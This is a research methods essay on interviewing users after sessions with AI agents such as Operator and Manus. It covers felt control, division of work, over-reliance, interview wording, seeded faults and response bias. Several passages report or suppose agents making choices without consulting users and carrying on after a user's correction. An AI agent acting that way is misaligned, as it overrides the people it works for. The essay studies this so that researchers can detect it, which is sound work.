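# Interviewing users after they work with an AI agent: questions that reveal lost control, uneven division of work and over-reliance

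## What an interview after the session can show

In a post-interaction interview, a researcher asks a person about a single session with a computer system soon after it ends. Researchers who study AI agents use these interviews to learn how the work went from the user's point of view, including whether the user felt in charge, who did which part, and what the software decided on its own. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or software on the user's behalf. By this definition, a system that opens a browser, compares hotels and picks a room is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not.

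Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. One task was to plan a three-day holiday with flights, lodging and things to see. One participant, P22, objected that the agent had gone ahead without asking about the room, such as whether it should have one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza.

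That is a missed request for input, a choice an agent makes alone when the user would have wanted to be asked first. The complaint also concerns task allocation, which is who carries out each step of the work and who decides it. P22 may have been glad to let the agent search but still have wanted to choose the bed. Felt control is the user's sense of directing what happens, which can differ from their actual power to change anything.

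Suppose P22 had asked for two beds and the agent had returned a plan with one. This would be one-way information flow, in which one side supplies information and the other neither responds to it nor uses it. The session would lack two-way communication. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes such communication as the key to user control and as the way user and agent reach "common ground" about the goal and how to achieve it. Now suppose P22 had paid for the trip without comparing the flight dates with the hotel dates. This would be over-reliance, which means accepting an agent's work without the checking needed to catch its errors.

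Researchers can study all this with semi-structured interviews, scales and logs, and they often combine them. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares questions but is free to follow up on the answers. A scale is a questionnaire with fixed items that people answer with a number. A log records, in order, what the user and agent did in the session, such as the prompts, the clicks and the pages they opened. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students rated the open-source agent OpenClaw on seven dimensions after each of five tasks and wrote in their own words which part of the task had been the most confusing or risky. Researchers can compare tasks by their ratings, but they need the written answers to learn what went wrong when a rating is low.

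### Why a finished task is not enough

An interview can show whether users felt in control of the work, which a task score does not measure. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 16 people plan trips with a system built on the language model GPT-4o, once with an ordinary version and once with a version that led the work and turned to the user at decision points. A script used a dataset to check whether each itinerary had valid flight numbers, followed the lodging rules, stayed within budget and avoided repeating restaurants. The agent-led version scored 86.7 percent on average and the ordinary one 72.7 percent. Yet some participants in the study, which also had a story-writing half, felt "carried along" by the strong guidance. Such a script cannot detect this because it checks only the itinerary, not how much the user shaped it. Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints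 to make the user's control more explicit.

Much the same happened with Operator and Manus. Participants mostly completed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple and doable. Even so, P26 wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and P23 wanted a stop button. Both products already let users take over the computer mid-task, but these two participants may have overlooked that function or found it too clumsy. Either way, a count of finished tasks would not have shown their complaint.

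The experience can also change while the product hardly does. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people two spreadsheet tasks each in Microsoft Excel, with an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent started one task immediately, but before the other it asked clarifying questions and laid out a plan that the user could edit. The workbooks were much alike, and nearly everyone was very satisfied with them (22 people with the planning version, 23 without). But participants preferred the planning version on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. Kumar and colleagues concede that only the planning version came with a tour of its interface, so this preference deserves somewhat less weight. Fourteen people praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan as a way to steer the agent, though only ten changed the first plan by any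 means, including chat, and only two edited it in the plan pane.

### The case against asking people why

Psychologists have good evidence that people often cannot accurately recount what happened and what influenced them, so interviews do not fill the gap neatly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed older experiments and added a series of their own, in which they changed one feature of a situation, measured whether the change affected what people did, and then asked those people what had affected them.

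In one of these, the researchers pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, among them "ocean" and "moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

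People also credit the wrong cause. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to weight one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving, and most then had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

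Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward. In the experiment that best supports this, women read a job applicant's file in which five details were varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would sway a person. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from .77 to .99. On the applicant's intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, both the readers' estimates (.94) and the outsiders' guesses (.98) matched the real effects almost perfectly. On how much the readers liked the applicant, their estimates correlated at −.31 with the real effects. Nisbett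 and Wilson therefore held that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

The same test raises doubts about much of what users say about agents. A user who says they trusted an itinerary because it listed its sources has given a reason that anyone could have supplied without being there. That reason may be true, or it may only sound plausible, like "best-known brand".

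The experiments have limits, most of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would sway people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. A shopper may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also do not show that people can never be accurate about what sways them. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people clearly know more than any observer about their own attention, sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans.

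### When a report can be trusted

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered with a model of where verbal reports come from. Whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a few items (they suggest about four), until new information displaces it. Some of it passes into long-term memory, where retrieval is slower and sometimes brings up the wrong thing. People can report what they attended to if they are asked while it is still in short-term memory, or if the question gives them a good cue for retrieving it later. They cannot report what never entered short-term memory, such as the inner steps of recognising something or of a routine that practice has made automatic. If an interviewer presses them for it, they infer an answer, usually without realising it.

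The form of the question therefore matters a lot. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials invites people to theorize about themselves. Ericsson and Simon contrast this with a technique from applied psychology, in which interviewers asked pilots back from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt acute disorientation or vertigo, and to describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on. Leading questions also weaken the evidence. A person can answer "yes" when asked about a particular intermediate goal without remembering anything, but could hardly describe that goal unprompted, in its place among the other steps, without some memory of the work.

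On this view, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected were to be expected. One question in their review was why a participant had accepted more electric shock than average. Participants had no memory that could answer this, because they weren't comparing themselves with the average during the experiment. Other participants had to say how they would have reacted to a story if one passage had been missing. Even Maier's cord experiment fits this view better than it first seems to, since all the participants who described reaching their solution in more than one step mentioned the hint.

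Ericsson and Simon's positive evidence includes a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule and then placed a card. They put the card somewhere other than where they had said in only 11 of 34,408 trials. That is impressive, but it concerns statements people made while they worked, so it supports thinking aloud more than an interview half an hour later. Ericsson and Simon also admit that nobody had yet run the studies that would show what people attend to in situations like those Nisbett and Wilson studied, so that part of their reply was speculation.

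The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon find that their own model yields the same list of things people do know as their opponents give (attention, sensations, emotions, evaluations, plans). They still disagree about whether people can observe the process that leads from one of these to the next. An interviewer does not have to settle that, because on either account a general "why" question asked some time after the event gets the least reliable answers, and a question about what the user wanted or noticed at one particular moment gets the most reliable ones.

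### Reports of experience and reports of behaviour

In interviews about agent sessions, it helps to distinguish reports of experience from reports of behaviour. "I felt shut out once it started filling in the form" reports an experience. "I checked most of the links" reports behaviour, which the speaker may have wrong and a log may be able to verify. To say how much they checked, people have to judge frequency, and they tend to think something is frequent when examples of it come easily to mind. Ericsson and Simon cite this tendency as a source of large errors. Someone who vividly remembers opening two links may sincerely report that they carefully reviewed twenty.

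An interview is therefore direct evidence of users' preferences and of how much control they felt they had. Logs don't record these, and users know them better than any observer. For example, 14 spreadsheet users praised the editable plan, which is good evidence that it made them feel in control but not that they used it. When a user says the agent should have asked for their input, they know best whether they wanted the question, but the log shows whether the agent asked it. A user who doesn't mention a missing question may still have wanted it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people seldom to cite things that did not happen as reasons for their judgments, so a user annoyed by the lack of a question may blame something else, such as the hotel.

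An interview provides only partial evidence of how the user and the agent divided the work. Users know which parts they did themselves and whether they minded, but they miss or misread much of what the agent does. For example, Operator repeatedly asked participants who were making slides to take over the computer and sign in to Google Slides. P19 thought this was a request to make the slides: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". P19 misunderstood the request but accurately described how the division of work felt. A researcher who had only the log would have seen an ordinary login request.

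Interviews are weakest at revealing over-reliance because, by definition, over-reliant users don't see the errors they would have to report. In the sessions run by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot, and many people working with Operator did not notice such errors when they occurred. "I didn't realize it was failing," said P30. If the researchers had asked only a general question about problems, a participant who missed an error would have given the same answer as one who had no trouble.

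Researchers therefore need to compare a user's answer about checking with a record of what happened. They can use a seeded fault, an error placed in the agent's work to see whether the user finds it. They can also use cued recall, which means asking about a moment while showing the user a recording or log of it. Cued recall cannot recover what the user never noticed, but it ties the question to a specific event and gives the user a cue for remembering it. For example, if the screen recording shows that the user opened the page with the hotel dates, the interviewer can ask what the user was looking for at that moment.

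## Planning the session and holding the interview

Many interview questions depend on choices that researchers make before the participant arrives. For example, an interviewer can ask what a user was looking for on a page of hotel dates only if the researchers recorded the screen. The Human Tool study of trip planning and story writing is a good example to work from, because Tang and colleagues printed their whole interview guide, and readers can learn as much from its weak points as from its strong ones.

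The study took place online with 32 people, half on each task. Each participant used both the agent-led system and the ordinary one, for 15 minutes each. After each run they filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview, and at the end they gave an interview comparing the two systems. The session lasted about an hour and a half.

### A task with something at stake

Participants need a task on which they have preferences of their own, because few people mind an agent choosing a hotel room if they don't care about the room. The trips in the Human Tool study fell short here because the scenarios supplied the preferences. One was a three-day trip from Las Vegas to Santa Maria for four people who had a $3,700 budget and liked American and Mediterranean food. The other was for two people who wanted a whole rental unit and preferred not to drive.

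The fixed constraints suited the script that checked the itineraries. But the interviewer later asked how the agent had handled the participant's personal preferences, and the answers are hard to interpret because those preferences belonged to an imaginary group. A participant who had no opinion on the restaurants had no reason to mind if the agent didn't ask about them. The story task was better in this respect, since the writers had to decide for themselves which plot they liked.

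A travel study can use a scripted task and still include choices that matter to the participant. The researchers fix the dates and the budget, leave the food and lodging to the participant, and ask them beforehand to write down which choices they would want to make themselves. The agent never sees the note. If the participant wrote "which part of town we stay in" and the agent picked a district without asking, the note is evidence that the agent should have asked, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. The drawback is that writing the note makes people think about control more than they might at home.

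Tang and colleagues came close to this. A day before the session, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about themselves, including one on how they divide decisions with an AI. The options ranged from making every decision themselves to trusting all of the AI's decisions. The answers went into a profile for the agent-led system, but an interviewer could also use them as a baseline, since a complaint about lost control means something different when it comes from someone who said the day before that they hand over most decisions.

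### A second system to compare

People who have used only one system choose their own standard for judging it. One person compares the agent with planning a trip by hand, and another compares it with a chatbot. Using a second system gives them a common standard. In the Human Tool study, both systems had the same language model, settings, interface, tools and time limits, and differed only in whether the agent could call on the user as a step in its plan. Tang and colleagues counterbalanced which system participants used first and varied which trip or story went with each system, so that neither practice nor an easier task could favour one system.

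Researchers can also use a comparison to give people more to talk about. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) studied ProbeAssist, a tool that suggests follow-up questions to an interviewer during a live conversation. Each of their 18 participants held three simulated interviews, one without AI and two with different versions of the tool. One version gave keywords on request, and the other offered complete questions unasked. Liu and colleagues made the versions this different to prompt reflection rather than to find the better one. A study of felt control could do the same with an agent that asks often and one that hardly asks.

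The researcher should introduce both systems in the same neutral words. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that a description can strongly affect how people evaluate a system. In one experiment, people preferred a robot they believed had many features, although the interface was the same. If a researcher calls one agent "proactive" and the other "standard", participants may repeat those descriptions in the interview.

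### A live agent or the same run for everyone

With a live agent, every participant has a different session. Two people may disagree about control because they want different things, or because the agent performed badly in only one of their sessions. Showing both the same recorded run removes the second possibility. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diagram of an agent's finished work helps people check it. They recorded a real agent carrying out office tasks, such as screening CVs, then replayed a chosen run to each of their 20 participants as if it were live, so everyone on a given task saw the same steps and the same error.

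A replay suits questions about checking much better than questions about control. The researchers know in advance exactly what there was to find, which helps with questions about checking. But the participants in this study had not written the request the agent was carrying out and could not change the recorded run. If asked whether the agent should have consulted them, they would have to imagine how they would have felt, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give little reason to trust such answers.

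A person can also play the agent. In *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022), a reference librarian played a search bot in the chat program Slack, and participants knew this from the start. The researchers wanted to avoid the differing expectations that people bring to a fully automated system. A human operator can make or withhold a request for input at the same step for every participant. But participants may be more forgiving of a librarian than of software, and their answers about control are then partly about working with a person.

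Some researchers hide the operator or describe a function that doesn't exist, and they then need to find out which participants believed them. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), a placebo study, 64 people were told that an AI system was adapting the pace of their task. When asked afterwards whether they had believed this, 27 said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. Because more than half had at least some doubt, it would be unwise to treat all 64 accounts as reports about an AI. For most interview studies of control, it is simpler to use a live agent and instruct it to check with the user, or not to, at one or two fixed steps.

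### What to log and whether to place a fault

Tang and colleagues logged each time the agent asked the user for input, why it asked and what it did with the reply. Such a log omits the times when the agent should have asked but didn't. To find those, researchers need a list of the choices the agent made alone, such as settling on one bed. They also need a record of the user's pauses, edits and takeovers, and of the pages and files the user opened. Wu and colleagues used screen recordings to mark whether the participant had looked at the output, the original request or the diagram. All the records should share one clock, so that an interviewer can jump from a line in the log to the same moment in the recording.

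A seeded fault is worth including when the study is about over-reliance. In a study of control it can do harm, because a participant who finds a serious error may talk about little else. Wu and colleagues searched the recorded runs for real faults and picked one run per task. In three runs the agent had made a mistake, such as accepting a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe. In the other two, the agent had followed a written request that was mistaken. Researchers should keep these cases apart in the interview, because a user who accepts the result of a mistaken request has missed a different kind of error than a user who accepts an agent's mistake.

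Participants must also be able to find the fault with the material in front of them, but not at a glance. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants judged the run correctly in slightly fewer than half of the sessions, which makes it possible to compare those who noticed the fault with those who didn't. If participants use two systems, each system needs a fault of similar difficulty.

### When to interview and when to hand out scales

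Ericsson and Simon's account of memory supports interviewing users straight after each run, while they can still tell the two sessions apart. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues asked participants after each run whether the task had succeeded and why they thought so, then had them describe the agent's main steps and tools. They saved the longer interview for the end. This approach records participants' judgements while they are fresh and spares them several long interviews.

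A full interview after the first run can affect the second because it shows participants what the researchers care about. A participant who has just answered a question about missing requests for input will watch for such omissions in the second run. Counterbalancing spreads this effect evenly over the two systems, as long as the researchers ask the same questions after each run.

Whether to give the rating scales before or after the interview involves a similar trade-off. Tang and colleagues gave them first, including their own 23-statement scale with items such as "The AI knows when to ask for my help." A participant who then brings up the timing of the agent's questions may have noticed it during the work or may have got the idea from the scale. If the interview comes first, spending ten minutes recounting annoyances may lower the ratings.

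A reasonable order is one open question about what happened, then a short rating scale, then the rest of the interview. The open question captures what participants mention on their own, and they give their ratings before any long discussion. While they fill in the scale, the researchers have a few minutes to look through the log and pick moments to ask about.

### The Human Tool guide and its gap

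The guide for the interview after "System A" has 20 entries in five blocks. In the first, on overall experience, participants briefly describe the session, its most memorable part, and any good or bad moments. The second covers the participant's abilities and the collaboration: whether the agent used the person's abilities, whether information flowed both ways, whether the agent inspired creative thinking, whether the task allocation was reasonable, and how much control the person felt they had. The third covers timing and decisions, including whether the agent asked for help at good moments, whether it ever failed to ask when it should have, and which decisions it should make alone. The fourth covers the interaction itself, such as the agent's wording, its efficiency, and whether users knew what they had to do. The last covers mental load, the effort of managing the agent, trust, and where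 the agent should have done more or less.

This list of topics is good because it includes lost control, task allocation, one-way information flow and missed requests for input, and puts the open description first. But the guide for "System B", evidently the ordinary version, has only 16 entries. It leaves out the questions about the participant's abilities, creative thinking, the timing of requests for help, and input the agent should have asked for.

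They may have thought that these questions did not apply to a system without the special mechanism for calling on the user. But they describe the ordinary version as asking clarifying questions when it was unsure, or going ahead on an assumption and labelling it as such. A user can say whether a clarifying question came at a good time. The question about missing input is meant to bring out assumptions the agent makes without asking, so it might have revealed the most about the system for which the guide omits it.

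As a result, the interviews cannot show whether users of the agent-led version experienced fewer missed requests. If eight people had described a missed request after using System A and two after using System B, the interview guide alone could have caused the difference. An interviewer could raise the subject anyway, but then only some participants would be asked about it. The ratings do allow a comparison, since everyone rated both systems on knowing when to ask for help. The ordinary version scored lower, and the missing interview questions could have explained why.

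Counterbalancing doesn't close the gap. People who used System A first heard the question about missing input before they used System B, so they were already alert to the problem, while people who used System B first had no warning before they used System A. Any effect of the question on what people notice is therefore limited to System B.

Counting each part separately, the comparative interview adds 14 questions, such as which system made people feel most productive and which made them feel most tired, bringing the total to 50. The two runs leave about an hour for the 50 questions and two rounds of questionnaires, so people can't have answered many of them in depth. A guide of eight or ten questions, the same for both systems, would give better material.

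### Holding the interview

Interviewers should begin with the broadest question and mention specific failures only near the end. Asking "Tell me what happened, from your first message until you stopped" lets the participant choose what to mention. Later, the interviewer can ask every participant, in the same words, whether there was a choice they would have liked to make themselves. The transcript should show which complaints came up before that question and which came after, since a yes to a direct question is weaker evidence than an unprompted complaint.

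Interviewers should also ask about specific moments before asking for overall judgements. A participant who starts by saying they felt in control may then pick memories that fit. Interviewers should first ask what was on the screen when the agent chose the flight, what the participant wanted at that point and what they did next. They can ask "How much did you direct the work overall?" after the participant has described several such moments.

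Cued recall, which uses a recording of the session to prompt memory, helps participants recall specific moments more exactly. Researchers should choose these moments by a rule set in advance, for example the first choice the agent made alone, the longest stretch without user action, and the last thing the user opened before accepting the result. Otherwise an interviewer tends to pick scenes that support the study's hypothesis. The interviewer starts the recording a little before the moment, stops it before the outcome appears, and asks what the participant was looking at or thinking about. The interviewer should accept "I don't remember" as an answer. After the participant answers, the interviewer plays the rest and asks what the participant makes of it now.

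Keeping the two answers apart matters because a recording also shows people things they missed the first time, and they can easily describe these as if they had noticed them during the session. To check for this, the researchers can use Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, showing the same clip to a few people who weren't in the session and asking what the user was probably thinking. If the outsiders give the same answers as the participants, the clip may be leading participants to make plausible guesses rather than helping them remember.

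Follow-up questions should not introduce ideas that the participant hasn't mentioned. When a participant says that the agent "just went off and did it", the interviewer can repeat "went off?" or ask what happened next. Asking "So you felt ignored?" would suggest a feeling the participant hasn't expressed. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) used one interviewer, trained to ask open and neutral questions, for all of its interviews. The interviewer prompted participants who gave thin answers and allowed a ten-minute break before the next part of the study. Using a single interviewer keeps the way questions are asked consistent, but any bias in how that person asks them affects every interview.

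Participants give thin answers for different reasons. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which describes a simulation for testing AI interviewers, draws on the interviewing literature to list six traits that shape what people say: knowledge of the topic, understanding of the question, ability to reflect on themselves, memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. A recording of the session helps a participant who has forgotten what happened, but does little for one who is embarrassed at not having checked the agent's work. That participant may need to hear that the study tests the agent, not the user.

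Several questions in the Human Tool guide push the participant towards an answer or ask two things at once. The table shows three of them with possible replacements.

| Printed question | Problem | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the Agent fully understand and utilize your capabilities?" | An agent can understand an ability without using it, and "fully" sets a standard that each person reads differently | "Which of the things you know about travel, if any, ended up in the plan?" |
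| "Was the language style natural and friendly?" | The style may be friendly but unnatural, and both words invite a yes | "How would you describe the way the agent wrote to you?" |
| "How did this interaction affect your level of trust in the Agent?" | It assumes that trust changed | "What, if anything, would you let this agent do unchecked next time?" |

The interviewer should ask all the other questions before revealing anything hidden, such as a seeded fault, a human operator, the hypothesis, or which system the researchers built. In the comparative interview, Tang and colleagues rightly waited until near the end to explain that one system was meant to lead the work and the other to follow the user. But the interviewer read out two scores much earlier, just after asking which system the participant preferred and before asking which had produced the best outcome and which had made them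 feel more confident. Whether participants had given these scores or received them for their work, hearing them could easily sway the later answers.

Just before the disclosure, the interviewer can ask what the participant thinks the study was about and whether anything seemed odd. Participants may want to revise their answers after the disclosure. These revisions are worth recording, but separately from the original answers, because participants now know what the study was about.

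### How far people say what the researcher hopes to hear

Participants still want to be helpful, even when the questions are carefully worded. Psychologists call the cues that participants use to work out what a researcher expects "demand characteristics". Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of these cues in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, reported in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. In the first experiment, the interviewer showed 200 men the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that one used her new video player. The clip on the phone with her player was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Those with a preference were about 2.5 times as likely to choose hers.

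The size of the bias depended on both the interviewer and the people interviewed. When a foreign interviewer spoke to auto-rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 chose her phone and 7 chose the other, a ratio of five to one. The ratio was 1.7 to one when a local interviewer spoke to university students. This was the smallest difference, and it could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad clip. When the foreign interviewer said the bad clip was playing on her new player, 27 of 50 (54 percent) preferred it, while 38 percent preferred the good clip. Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad clip still rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

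The reasons people gave are the most worrying part for interview research. One student who had watched two identical clips told the interviewer, "You are having a better frame rate." Others gave equally detailed and sincere explanations, and Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants really believed the interviewer's phone was better. A detailed, specific answer can therefore still be biased in this way, although researchers often treat the detail as proof that it isn't.

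Agent studies differ in some ways from the Bangalore interviews, which lasted two or three minutes. The interviewer there openly stated her stake, and she had much higher status than the drivers. People who have worked with an agent for 15 minutes can also draw on more experience than people who have watched a 21-second clip. But researchers very often test their own system, as Tang and colleagues did, and a participant may guess which one it is.

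There is also evidence that the problem is smaller than it looks. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the experiment's effects. But an interview is less like knowing a hypothesis than like telling an inventor to their face that their invention is worse.

Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from any particular design, ask for facts more than opinions, and compare the answers with other data. They also suggest narrowing the social gap between interviewer and participant. In *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), for example, programmers compared summaries in random order without knowing which method had produced each one. Agents that behave differently are harder to disguise, but interviewers can at least give them neutral names.

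In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), the researchers tested their own system on four people and chose a session leader who neither supervised nor evaluated any of them. All four still belonged to the researchers' institution, so they may have wanted to please them to some extent. The safest choice is an interviewer from outside the development team who can truthfully say they didn't build either system.

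Logs help, but they may not show how people usually behave, because people may check an agent's work more carefully when they know someone is watching. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) concludes that studies involving computers often don't control for such influences, particularly on objective measures such as performance.

### Letting an AI hold the interview

If people adjust their answers to please an interviewer, one option is to have an AI hold the interview instead. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used two customised versions of ChatGPT as interviewers in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*. One asked software developers how they restructure existing code. The other asked professionals and students how they use generative AI in Scrum, a common way of organising software projects. Participants talked to the AI by voice for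 10 to 15 minutes on their own devices, then sent the researchers a summary written by the AI. Within three days the team had 66 submissions to analyse, half from each group.

Of these 66 people, 60 felt comfortable with the session, 63 found the questions clear, and 31 (47 percent) ticked a statement that they had felt less pressure than in an interview with a human researcher. But Gheyi and colleagues held no human-led interviews for comparison, so those 31 were comparing the session with one they remembered or imagined. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up halfway. Feeling less pressure doesn't show that people said more or were more truthful.

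The AI interviewer's probing looks weak. Only 13 of the 66 (19.7 percent) said that follow-up questions helped them give more detailed answers. Nineteen found the questions too generic, and 19 said the AI was not sensitive enough to their answers. This is a serious weakness in a post-interaction interview, because the useful material usually comes from the second or third question about a single moment. The AI interviewer also had no log or recording to work from, though researchers could give one to a future version.

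Half of the summaries were no longer than 442 words, and Gheyi and colleagues did not systematically collect the full conversations, so nobody can tell what the AI left out or rephrased. One submission contained no usable interview, and two covered a different topic from the one on the participant's form. An AI-led interview needs a full transcript labelled with the same participant number as the log.

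An AI that interviews people about AI appears to have a stake in their answers. In half of these interviews, ChatGPT asked people about tools such as ChatGPT, much as the interviewer in Bangalore asked about her own video player. Liu and colleagues cite the view, from research begun by Nass and others, that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers. If that extends to voice assistants, some participants will be polite about AI when an AI interviews them.

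Other evidence suggests the opposite. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or to an interviewer over an intercom. Those who used the computer showed less social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. A user might therefore find it easier to admit to an AI that they never checked the itinerary. But the computer in the study only displayed questions, so the result may not apply to an AI that holds a conversation.

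When an AI conducts the interview, participants are also interacting again with the kind of system being studied. A participant who complains that an agent ignored their answers may then meet an interviewer that seems to do the same, and their comments can mix the two complaints. Using a different company's model for the interviewer, with a different name and voice, would make the complaints easier to separate.

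An AI can also support a human interviewer, as ProbeAssist does. Interviewers who tried it valued its help with probing but resisted it when it seemed to assess or compete with them. Researchers disagree about whether to tell interviewees that an AI is involved, because knowing this may change what people say, and in a study of AI agents it may well do so. But the AI is processing participants' words, so its involvement belongs in the consent form at the start, not in the disclosure at the end.

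An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show all participants the same recorded run, randomly assign each to a human or AI interviewer using the same guide, and keep full transcripts. They could then compare how many of the choices the agent made without being asked each group mentioned, and how many participants in each group admitted to accepting the result without opening any sources.

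## Questions about control

Researchers often ask about control with one broad question, such as "How was your sense of control?" The Human Tool guide, for example, asks participants how much control they felt they had. A participant can truthfully answer "pretty good, mostly" without telling the researcher what to change.

People mean different things by control. In *Mixed-Initiative Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six people work on two product ideas, one with ChatGPT and the other with Contextify, a chat system that draws the conversation as a map and lets users choose which messages the model uses. In interviews afterwards, participant P4 linked control to seeing which information the system was using. Participant P2 linked it to simplicity and preferred to manage whole projects rather than single messages. A more detailed map might make P4 feel more in control and P2 less.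 A single rating of control would mix these two meanings, and six people are too few to show which is more common.

The broad question also requires users to combine different moments into one judgement. Someone may feel in charge while writing the request, lost while the agent fills in a form, and in charge again when reading the result. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that people asked for such a summary tend to theorize instead of remembering. And because the answer doesn't refer to a specific event, nobody can compare it with the log.

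### Four questions in place of one

An interviewer learns more by splitting the question into four:

1. Was there a moment when you wanted to stop, change or undo something?
2. Did you know how to do that?
3. If you tried, what happened?
4. Would you want to have that power at all?

Two users can give the same answer to the broad question for different reasons. Suppose both report a low sense of control after an agent has booked them a hotel. One wanted different dates but didn't know that the agent accepted messages while it was working, and needed a clearer interface. The other typed the correction, but the agent carried on with the old dates. That user needed an agent that follows corrections.

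The interviewer should ask the first three questions together, about one moment at a time. The interviewer should ask everyone the fourth question, including people who never wanted to step in, because some of them may have been glad to leave the work alone.

### What novices said about Operator and Manus

The study by Shome and colleagues has material on all four questions, although it does not divide the subject this way. Its 31 participants were novices, though most used chatbots often. Each joined a one-hour video call and did two tasks of up to 20 minutes with Operator or Manus. The tasks came from a set of three: planning a holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on education, health or career. Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer asked from time to time what they thought was happening and what they expected next. After each task, they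 answered interview questions and completed a usability scale. The tasks left only about 20 minutes for the introduction, both interviews and the forms.

The appendix lists four sample interview questions: what participants would change about the experience if they could "wave a magic wand", how they would do the task in future, whether anything surprised them, and whether they were ever unsure what to do next.

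None of these questions mentions control, which is a strength because any complaint about control is then the participant's own idea. The magic-wand question can bring out a wish to stop or change something, and the question about being unsure can show that someone didn't know how to do so. The question about doing the task in future may reveal whether a person wants to delegate it at all. But no sample question asks whether an attempt to correct the agent worked. The interviewers also asked questions beyond the printed ones, so they may have prompted some complaints more than others. Shome and colleagues mostly report "several" or "many" users, so readers cannot tell how common each complaint was.

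**Wanting to stop, change or undo something.** P23 wanted the stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each prompt. A good answer includes a purpose like this and the moment when the user would have stopped, changed or undone something.

A participant may express such a wish even if the product had the function. The researchers' codebook, or list of labels for marking up the transcripts, has a label for users who liked being able to stop the agent mid-task, so at least some people seem to have found a way. The participant may also have formed the wish only after a disappointing result. The interviewer can ask what was on the screen when the participant first wanted to stop the agent, then check the recording for signs of that wish, such as a half-typed message.

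Manus accepted new messages while it was working and invited users to send them. Some participants missed the invitation. Others saw it but held back because they feared a new message would derail the agent or lose its progress. These users could truthfully have said they knew how to step in, so the interviewer needs a follow-up such as "What did you think would happen if you did?"

The "Take Over" button, which gives the user the mouse and keyboard of the agent's computer, caused a different misunderstanding. P19 thought Operator was asking them to make the slides when it was asking them to log in. P19 could have known where the button was without knowing what it was for, so a participant's "yes, I knew how" is weak evidence. A better test is to say "Show me how you would have stopped it there" and watch. This test should come at the very end of the session because it teaches participants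 about the controls.

Interviewers can ask users whether their attempts to correct the agent worked. Several participants believed that starting again would be faster and more effective than asking the agent to correct its work. P31 asked the agent to remove a block of text from one slide, and this seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides. This answer is revealing because it describes what P31 tried, what P31 expected and what happened instead.

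The belief alone is weaker evidence, because a user who restarts without trying a correction may be wrong about what the agent could have done. Only the log can show whether a failed correction came first. But inexperience is unlikely to explain all of these restarts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, and one of them, P02, had the same habit. P02 found that an agent doesn't get back on track when given better information, so P02 stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts over. Restarting is also a form of control, though an inefficient one, so a person who restarts three times may feel fully in charge and still be annoyed.

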